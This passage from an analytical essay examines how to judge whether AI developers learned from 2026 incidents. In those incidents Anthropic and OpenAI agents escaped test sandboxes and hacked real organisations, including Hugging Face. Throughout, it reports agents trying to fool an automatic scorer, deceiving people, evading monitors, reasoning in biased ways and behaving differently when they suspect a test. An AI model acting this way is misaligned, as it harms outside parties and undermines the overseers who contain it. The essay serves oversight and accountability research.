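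A simple coverage check would probably have found the missing classifiers. Each day, a program could send one forbidden test question through every route to a model and confirm that the classifier blocks it and that an entry appears in the log. The list of routes should come from billing or network records, because a list kept by the safety team will leave out any route the team has forgotten. Counting alarms would also have helped. The later review found about 109 high-risk transcripts a month, many of them from red-teamers, whose job was to ask dangerous questions. The original classifiers might have flagged a different number, but eleven months without an alarm on a route used by red-teamers should have raised suspicion.

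### Two explanations of the same incidents

Fixes for Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents are harder to check, because the company changed its account of what had gone wrong. During hacking exercises built by an outside partner, Claude models reached real organisations' systems through an internet connection left open by a misconfiguration. On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had called their surroundings a simulation, so they seemed to have attacked real targets believing these were part of the exercise. On that account, an effectiveness check would only need to test whether the environments were now cut off from the internet.

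In September Anthropic withdrew much of this. It had tested separate copies of Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, by showing them pieces of evidence the model had encountered, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps during the incident. Anthropic concluded that two faults in the models had contributed: biased reasoning, in which they read the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said.

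Because of the revision, checking the fix now takes two tests. The first should measure whether the environment is sealed, which is still the most direct way to stop such incidents. Anthropic believes they would not have happened in an isolated environment. The second should measure what the models do when an environment is misconfigured, because that will eventually happen again.

Anthropic looked for a single root cause of the biased reasoning and could not find one. Its best lead is that it trained the released version of Mythos 5 without some tasks it had prepared. These tasks were impossible to complete and rewarded the model for accepting that. Anthropic left them out partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them more usable. It now calls the omission a mistake. In an experiment, it continued training a half-trained Mythos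 5 with a larger set of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

That is good evidence that this kind of training helps, because both models started from the same point. It does not explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse than its predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, had a worse average than Mythos 5 on the same scale, but took harmful actions far less often when Anthropic later recreated the incident in simulation.

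Faulty training tasks may be another cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The company had adopted automated review well before the incidents, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so some faulty environments stayed in use. An assessor who asked only whether Anthropic reviewed its training tasks would not have learned that reviewers were dismissing valid flags.

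### The measures of 31 August

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents. On 31 August it announced the measures under which it had resumed them. A new classifier monitors internal tests as they run. If a model tries to leave its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest internal exercises to stronger isolation. Outside partners that test models with reduced safeguards must by default keep exercises off the internet and verify this before each evaluation. They must also state what is out of bounds and monitor continuously, and they should confirm that the task is possible.

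Outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's word that these measures are in place, although METR is investigating. Anthropic disclosed that a company-wide security effort begun in April had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. It also said that in August, some risky training environments did not yet have a suitable version of the classifier, and the practices for customers who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards were still in preparation.

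Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents to see whether they worked. The new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. An older system, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 50% of that model's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning made the actions seem to have no real consequences. Counting the installed monitors would not have revealed this problem. Anthropic is now changing the system.

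There is also some evidence about the rule that prompts should state what is out of bounds. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder to leave other systems alone. The model stopped at once 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but stopped only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. The original runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a sentence at the start of such a run is a weak action in the sense of the previous section, and the other measures should not depend on it.

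An outside tester could check the August measures with a drill. The tester would arrange with Anthropic to connect one partner's environment only to a dummy network and leave a harmless fault in it, without telling the staff who run the environment. The fix passes if the inspection before the run finds the fault, or if the monitor ends the run and a person responds within, say, 15 minutes. Ten drills a year at randomly chosen partners would test adoption, coverage and effect together.

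### The retests

Anthropic also tested the models themselves in a simulated exercise with no permitted solution. It ran the exercise 150 times and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. To see whether the problem went beyond hacking, it gave models impossible tasks in ordinary software and data work and counted how often they tried to cross their sandbox boundary.

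| Model, in Anthropic's order | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave its sandbox in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The fall from about 80% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is much too large to be chance, since 150 runs give a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points. But Mythos 5 is an outlier, and comparing later models with the worst one exaggerates the improvement. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did no better in the hacking exercise than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and slightly worse on these numbers. The other column is more encouraging, because rates there were high for the older models too and are much lower for the newest. It is also the better test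 of a general fix, because its tasks look less like the published incidents.

Neither column can show that the August measures worked. Most of those measures concern environments and monitors, and Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely until it analysed the incidents. Anthropic regards the improvement as a by-product of other changes in training. The improvement is still good news about the risk, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic learned from this failure.

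A third simulation shows why a test should include a model that is expected to fail. Anthropic recreated part of the attack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and none of its eight production models carried out the attack. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that allowed cheating did so in 38% of runs, so the simulation could produce the behaviour. But Mythos 5 also scored zero, so the result is not evidence that later models had improved.

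A separate incident in July prompted the British institute to run its own retests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated versions of that incident and compared seven models' actions with their answers when asked about the same situation. Six of them, including Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, frequently went on with an attack that they said would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs even when the notes it was working from included an instruction not to.

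### When a model suspects a test

The main reason to doubt a result like Mythos 5.1's 0% is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, which can change how it behaves. The UK AI Security Institute tested a later Anthropic model, Mythos 5.2, before its release and found that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the worst case, according to Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, a model capable of deceiving people recognises the tests, behaves well in them and acts differently in use.

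A low average rate of misbehavior can't rule out a high rate in the runs that most resemble real use. Suppose a model misbehaved in 3% of runs overall, but only in the 4% where it never considered that it was being tested. It would then have misbehaved in 75% of those. This isn't an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because the 3% is invented and a model that considers whether it is being tested may well decide that it isn't.

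Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks its targets are fake has less reason to hold back. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 had more reason to hold back because it thought its conduct was being examined. Its reasoning more often mentioned that the exercise might be a test of its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

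An assessor therefore needs to know whether awareness of being tested makes a model behave better or worse, and by how much. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes the Mythos 5.2 system card for giving little help with this. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But as cheema observes, Anthropic did not estimate how the choices changed. It could start by publishing separate rates of harmful action for runs with and without signs of suspicion. Because suspicious runs may differ in other ways, it could also suppress the internal signals of suspicion and rerun the same cases. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need enough access to do this themselves.

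Until such results exist, failures in these tests should count for more than passes. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has said it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said the same about real people.

### Passing the last test

A fix can also fit the published incident too closely. Anthropic has made its recreated scenarios a standard part of testing before release. This is sensible, but the company will now see each candidate model's scores on them before deciding what to ship, and over time it will tend to choose versions that do well on these particular scenarios. It has also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others can study it. If the transcript ends up in later models' training data, a good score in 2027 might reflect familiarity with that incident.

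Tests that the developer has never seen are the best protection against overfitting. The UK institute built 100 simulated scenarios for its investigation. An outside body could keep similar scenarios secret and run them once on each new model. If a model did much worse on these than on the developer's own scenarios, that would be a sign of overfitting.

Given both problems, a likelihood ratio of about 2 in favour of effective learning seems fair for the retests. The ratio would be 2, for example, if 80 out of 100 developers whose changes had worked would report falls like these, compared with 40 out of 100 whose models had mainly become better at recognising tests or handling the known scenario. This raises a 20% prior to 33% and a 50% prior to 67%. The ratio applies only to how the models behave, not to whether the environments are sealed.

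### Evidence from real use

Simulations can show what a model does in a given situation, but not how often the situation comes up. Anthropic's automated testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and the company does not know how often real users set impossible tasks or leave the limits of a model's authority unclear. So a 30% rate in a test could correspond to one incident in a thousand ordinary runs or one in ten million.

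The new monitors could supply the missing figure. If Anthropic published the number of blocked attempts per million internal runs for each model, along with the type of work, outsiders could compare Mythos 5.2 with its predecessors as they would compare any other incident rates. Evaluation awareness would matter less because the model would be doing real work, though it might still behave differently if it suspected it was being monitored.

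The counts would need to be reported with a detection rate, and detection seems to be getting harder. The institute asked models to try to leave simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The tested version had no safeguards, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind these results, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A monitor that passed its check in spring could therefore fail in December, even if the monitor itself had not changed. Developers can measure the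 detection rate by regularly planting harmless, known violations among the runs and counting how many the monitor catches.

Car regulators already combine their own tests with evidence from the road. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because the controls on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the cars a software update with more warnings. In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation of the original defect and opened a recall query, as it later did with Waymo.

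NHTSA found problems with each part of the fix. Owners had to opt in to some of it and drivers could easily reverse it, so a car that had received the update was not necessarily using all of it. When the agency tested cars with the driver-monitoring camera covered, the warnings began the same way before and after the update. The agency also identified 20 crashes of cars that had received the update, but that number cannot show whether crashes became rarer without the miles driven on Autopilot before and after it. NHTSA asked Tesla for detailed data.

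More than a year later, the agency had still not announced whether the recall had worked. It had opened the inquiry without publishing a standard for the recall to meet or a deadline. Meanwhile, owners kept using Autopilot with the update.

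## Telling learning from reputation management

Until test results and incident rates are available, most of an assessor's evidence is the developer's own response: an apology, a technical report, a new policy and perhaps a new committee. A developer will produce all of these whether it has learned or is only managing its reputation, because either way it has to satisfy the same customers, journalists and regulators.

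### Decoupling

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how an organisation can adopt a policy without changing what it does. They argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations set up the departments and procedures outsiders expect, because these bring legitimacy and money. When the procedures get in the way of daily work, managers keep them separate from the work and avoid checking closely whether anyone follows them. Meyer and Rowan called this *decoupling*. An AI developer would be decoupling if it gave its safety team the right to stop a launch but scheduled launches before the team's tests would finish.

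Westphal and Zajac tested the idea on executive pay in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994), using data on 570 of the largest American companies over about two decades. Many of the companies adopted plans that tied the chief executive's pay to long-term results, then made little or no use of them. In a later paper, they found that investors tended to welcome such plans even when companies didn't use them, so a company can benefit from a reform that is only symbolic.

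The chemical industry offers a case closer to AI safety. Its American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) compared 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Plants whose owners had joined emitted 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants whose owners had not. The programme did not yet require outside certification. The companies that joined may have differed in ways the comparison missed, but membership was poor evidence that a plant was cleaner.

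An assessor can look for gaps between a developer's policy and its practice on occasions when following the policy would have required a large sacrifice. For example, a rule that lets the safety team stop a launch is untested until the team wants to stop one.

### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when an action can reveal something that an observer can't see. He considered employers who can't observe how able applicants are. Employers can infer ability from a degree, even if the applicant learned nothing useful, provided that less able people find it harder to get. Such an action is called a *costly signal*, though the name is slightly misleading, because the action must be harder for people who lack the quality than for those who have it.

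Suppose that regaining the public's trust is worth $50 million to a developer. Opening its internal messages to investigators would cost $10 million, mostly in staff time, if it had fixed its problems, and $80 million if it had not, because of what the investigators would find. Only a developer that had fixed its problems would gain by opening its messages. A $20 million advertising campaign about safety would be worthwhile for either developer, so running one would not show whether a developer had fixed its problems.

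ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic is temporarily moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. This is expensive, but it is better evidence of effort than of learning. A developer that had misunderstood its failures could do the same for about the same price, and Anthropic has other reasons to want better security, such as keeping competitors from stealing its models.

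### Ranking the signs

The table ranks six signs by how much their likelihood in the year after a serious failure differs between a developer that is learning effectively and one that is managing its reputation. The figures are guesses, as in earlier examples.

| Sign | Out of 100 that had learned effectively | Out of 100 managing their reputation | Likelihood ratio for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
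| Publishes a failure of its own fix | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| Gives outsiders broad access and lets them publish | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Acts on the objections of its staff and keeps them | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Delays a product to deal with the cause | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Discloses an incident before anyone exposes it | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Makes an admission against its own interest | 60 | 30 | 2 |

Publishing the failure of a fix comes first because it renews attention to an old incident and undermines the developer's earlier assurance. Anthropic did something close to this when it reported that one of its newer monitors would have missed its most serious break-in. It also conceded that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, and that it had never tested models in a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. A developer could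 fake this sign by confessing to a minor failure, or to one it had already dealt with. Anthropic was able to report the weak monitor alongside a newer one that caught the behaviour. It also cites the difficulty of such testing as a reason to slow down frontier AI development, so it has a political motive for publicising some of its failures.

Outside access is nearly as strong a sign of learning, but only if the outsiders choose what to examine. A developer can fake outside scrutiny by inviting respected people to answer a narrow question and then citing them when asked a broader one.

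How a developer treats staff who object helps show whether it has learned, because most of them are hard to fool about what happens inside the company. But outsiders seldom hear about objections that managers accepted. A company can also keep a critic employed but stop inviting them to meetings, and a dismissal that looks like retaliation may have an ordinary cause.

A delayed release can be evidence that a developer takes a safety problem seriously, because delay costs revenue and a developer that sees no real problem has little reason to accept it. But the product may have been late anyway, or the developer may have been short of computing power. The next section examines OpenAI's 2026 training pauses with these explanations in mind. A prompt release can suggest the opposite. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had deployed its Astra model within weeks of its agents'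 attack on other companies. By the senator's account, OpenAI had acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor. The question is fair, but OpenAI could have had safeguards that made up for the difference.

Early disclosure is hard to interpret because a developer may know that exposure is coming. OpenAI confirmed its agents' use of the German wiki only after Reuters had reported it, so it deserves no credit for that. It was much quicker about Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the company found evidence of its agents' role on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. By then Hugging Face had announced the break-in and, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, contacted the FBI. Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins before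 any public report of them, but nine days after OpenAI's admission had made such incidents front-page news. It found the fourth while preparing files for outside investigators. Both companies deserve some credit, but less than they would for disclosing something nobody was ever likely to find.

Admissions come last because their wording varies a lot. OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals" identified in its report could have led it to respond sooner. OpenAI took some legal risk by writing this, since it could help a plaintiff's lawyer, but the sentence leaves out who missed the signals. An admission that a particular manager overruled a particular warning would deserve a ratio well above 2, while one that only repeats what newspapers have already established deserves 1.

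If an observer starts out thinking that learning and reputation management are equally likely, and the developer then publishes an account of a failed fix, the probability of learning would rise to 86%. If the same document also contains the early disclosure and the admissions, the observer should not multiply in the ratios for those signs, because all three reflect a single decision to publish the document. The absence of a sign is usually weak evidence. On the figures above, 70 of the 100 developers that had learned would publish no account of a failed fix, compared with 95 of the 100 managing their reputation, so the absence of one favors reputation management by a ratio of only about 1.4.

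### The questions prosecutors ask

American prosecutors face a similar problem when a company under investigation says it has reformed. The Criminal Division of the Department of Justice publishes the questions they use in *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, which it revised in September 2024. The answers can affect whether prosecutors charge the company, how large a penalty they seek and whether they require an outside monitor. They look out for a "paper program", which is decoupling under another name. Several of their questions apply to AI developers with hardly a change:

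- What does the company think caused the misconduct, did it find systemic problems, and who took part in the analysis?
- Did earlier audits, complaints or investigations give it a chance to detect the problem, and why did it miss that chance?
- What has it changed to make the same or similar misconduct less likely, and do the changes address the causes and missed chances it identified?
- Did it hold supervisors accountable as well as the people who broke the rules?
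- Does it track lessons from its own earlier problems and from other companies in its industry?

In a 2022 memo, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco told prosecutors assessing companies with earlier violations to consider whether the old and new misconduct had the same root causes and whether it happened under the same management. The Justice Department also accepts that misconduct doesn't by itself prove that a compliance programme was ineffective. Similarly, one repeated incident doesn't prove that an AI developer learned nothing.

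Publicity helps least in answering the question about missed chances. OpenAI conceded that it had some early signals. A full answer would explain who saw them, what they thought the signals meant and why nobody stopped the agents. If the answer is vague, prosecutors can demand documents, but an outside assessor can only note which questions a developer's published report leaves open.

### Six days at OpenAI

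OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and the terms they worked under. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of computing credits supplied by OpenAI.

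OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work, and it removed some details of how it had trained the main model involved. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

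The investigators could not run that model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. They had so much text to read that they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%. They found that it often sided with the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

Some readers objected to calling this independent. OpenAI chose the dates, had a say in the questions, could delete what it disliked and can decline to invite the same people next time. In another industry, an investigator who accepted such terms would have trouble calling their work independent. METR's own standard is also much higher. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, and it expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

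OpenAI extended the investigators' access when they ran into its limits. It had planned one two-day visit but invited them back twice. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, it gave them 1,196, selected by a simple search for any use of the agents' main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to a transcript, and concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. OpenAI would have had little reason to make that check possible if it had wanted only the appearance of scrutiny.

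The investigation also changed the public account. OpenAI first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers, and that most of those that joined the attack were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. A developer that believed the first account might have focused on hiding the answers better.

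However, the report has a serious gap as evidence of whether OpenAI learned, because the agreement ruled out examining the fixes and left out the days after 13 July. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes OpenAI's own report that agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters between 13 and 19 July. The access granted under the agreement therefore falls well short of the kind that earned a ratio of 5 in the table. A ratio of about 1.5 to 2 seems fair, mostly because of the two extra visits.

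### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with METR about its four break-ins is more generous. It runs for an initial eight weeks, gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. Anthropic says METR can have as much time as it thinks necessary, but under the agreement both must consent to any extension. These are promises of access, whereas OpenAI's visitors published 91 pages within seven weeks of the attack. The reviews of Anthropic that METR published in October and November covered other subjects, not the break-ins or Anthropic's response to them.

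Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. The company made no redactions, but the reviewers had worked only from its internal risk report.

Anthropic then widened the access, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access like an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. Anthropic can still require the team to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

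METR had meanwhile been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors, which is a plausible reason because the evidence concerned how quickly it builds better models. The redactions still leave readers to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

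Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, disputes that METR deserves that trust, because it has too few staff, close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant in a comparable position would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's own criteria for independence rule out financial or operational dependence on the company, yet METR's team uses the company's offices, equipment and computing credits. Any auditor who works on site depends on the client to some extent, but most have legal backing if the client makes them leave.

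One way to test an evaluator's independence is to see whether it publishes conclusions unfavorable to the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but adds that those models may plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic allowed METR to publish that. But METR also lets Anthropic edit some of its work. METR (2026) drafted the summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reviewed and edited the text, and METR signed off on the result. Readers can't tell from the final version what the first draft said.

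### What staff report

Employees can see whether managers follow a policy when it conflicts with other goals. In July 2024, the Washington Post article *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* reported that safety staff had felt pressure to rush their tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date. People the paper spoke to said the company squeezed the tests into a week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025, Cristina Criddle's Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that testers who once had months now sometimes had days. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient.

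Most of these sources were anonymous, and people who leave or complain are not a representative sample of a workforce. Still, the two newspapers described the same problem nine months apart, each time involving a different model. Under the rule for choosing how to describe a failure, this repetition is a reason to consider OpenAI's priorities as a cause, but it does not establish that deadlines contributed to the failures of 2026.

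At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

The three give different accounts of why they were fired. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and he says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to it for recruiting, and its IT staff had not completed her request to remove that access. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate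 interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to the press any concerns about how well OpenAI can monitor Astra, and warned that the company might use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

OpenAI rejects this. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes its statement that a thorough investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give details or link the dismissals to METR.

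Both accounts could be partly true. A company that gives outsiders access to secrets needs rules about who may share what, and a safety researcher can break them. Managers can also ignore a rule for years, then enforce it against people they find inconvenient. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules. The timing, about five weeks after METR and Redwood published their report, is suspicious but fits either account, since an investigation of how staff had handled information would probably come around then too. A ratio of about 1.5 in favour of reputation management seems enough for now.

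Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, they may discourage the remaining staff from speaking frankly to outside investigators, and the letter describes colleagues as already afraid. OpenAI's next serious incident can test the letter's warning about auditors. If OpenAI gives METR or a similar body at least as much access to that incident, that will count against the critics' account. If the next investigation is narrower, or never happens, the ratio should rise.

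### When the motive matters

One view is that an assessor should measure the risk and ignore the developer's motives, because a person whose email assistant has stopped leaking data does not care whether the company fixed it out of conscience or fear of bad publicity.

There is good evidence that pressure can reduce risk. Platformer reports that the evaluation lab Transluce tested several generations of chatbots on 690,853 simulated users in distress. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each explicitly endorsed suicide in 2% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 3%, while the current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google never did. GPT-4o reinforced users' delusions in 82% of conversations, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but xAI's Grok 4.5 still did so in 36%. Platformer attributes the improvement partly to lawsuits over users' suicides. The timing is consistent with that, though better training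 methods could explain some of it. Even if the companies acted only to avoid being sued, people in distress are safer as a result.

A developer's motive matters when the assessor needs to predict what it will do once attention fades. Suppose two developers each had 10 incidents in the year before a scandal and 2 in the year after it. The first changed how it works and stays at 2 a year. The second moved engineers onto the problem during the press coverage, moves them back when the coverage ends, and then has 8 incidents a year. Their records are identical one year after the scandal, but after three years the first has had 6 incidents and the second 18.

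Drug companies' extra caution after a serious error faded in much this way. Platformer's 2024 article *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a similar cycle at technology companies, in which executives prioritize a new safety team for a while, then lose enthusiasm and gradually cut its funding. When the team's members protest in public, the company dissolves the team and announces that safety is now everyone's job.

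How much a developer's motive matters therefore depends on the decision. A customer signing a one-year contract can mostly rely on the current incident rate. A regulator deciding whether to end special supervision also has to consider motive, because the supervision may be keeping the rate down. Motive also matters more for failures that outsiders can't easily see. Grieving families can sue over a chatbot's advice, but the public won't notice that a scoring program has read a model's private reasoning. A developer that responds only to pressure therefore has little reason to look for such errors.

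Liability and inspection can keep a developer careful even without good motives, but only while they remain in force. Where they are weak, the assessor should check back about a year after press coverage stops to see whether the safety team still has its staff and budget, and whether the developer still reports failures that nobody had asked about.

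## A complete assessment: OpenAI's containment failures in 2026

In May, July and September 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of the closed environments where the company was training and testing them. OpenAI made a quick repair in early July, announced a much larger programme of changes in August and tightened its controls again before resuming training on 1 October. An assessor should ask whether OpenAI has changed how it works in a way that keeps agents under training or test from reaching outside systems, which is a separate question from whether its public products are safe.

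The assessor sets the prior before counting any escapes. Effective learning gets 0.30, which is in the lower half of the range suggested earlier for AI developers. The breach of Hugging Face was costly and public, which favours learning, but it had several entangled causes, which makes learning harder. Insufficient change gets 0.40, because organisations usually change something after a public failure. Reputation management gets the remaining 0.30, which is fairly high, because OpenAI had a strong reason to look safe. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings.

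### What OpenAI knew, and when

Most of the dates up to July come from OpenAI's technical report and a summary OpenAI published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents left messages for one another, then reached the internet | An internal team saw both in late May |
| 26–27 June | Agents took control of a shared internal service, and a security tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that nobody needed to stop it |
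| 4–7 July | The service failed, OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July and closed the access it knew about, and tests resumed on 7 July | The leaders of the response knew of the intrusion but not of the messages or their significance |
| 8–13 July | Agents regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody had noticed |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led staff to the agents, and OpenAI told the public | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July |
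| 18 August | OpenAI announced its new measures and a two-week training pause | |
| 20 September | Another agent gained limited internet access | OpenAI stopped it after 2.5 hours |
| 25 September | OpenAI disclosed the escape and stopped training again | |
| 1 October | Training resumed | |

Someone at OpenAI therefore knew roughly eight weeks before the company understood what its agents had done. Warnings stalled in late May and again on 27 June, so the people who closed the access on 5 July lacked two important facts that their colleagues already had. The second stall is not yet evidence that OpenAI failed to repair its reporting, because its leaders had not yet learned of the first. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected.

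*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI wrote in its technical report only that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but it admitted fault in the summary, where it wrote that they "should have". To judge without hindsight how bad the mistake was, an outsider would need to know how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff handled in those weeks.

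OpenAI had also seen agents misbehave elsewhere. In a July post about models that work on long tasks, it described pausing internal use of a new model after a series of incidents and rebuilding the safeguards around it. But it had not worked out how to contain models during hacking tests, which needed their full abilities.

### The July repeat

An assessor using only what OpenAI knew by 20 July would describe the failure as the lack of a second, independent control to keep agents off the internet once they got past the first. Under that description, an agent that reached a public website by some other route would count as a repeat, but a customer who got hacking advice from ChatGPT would not.

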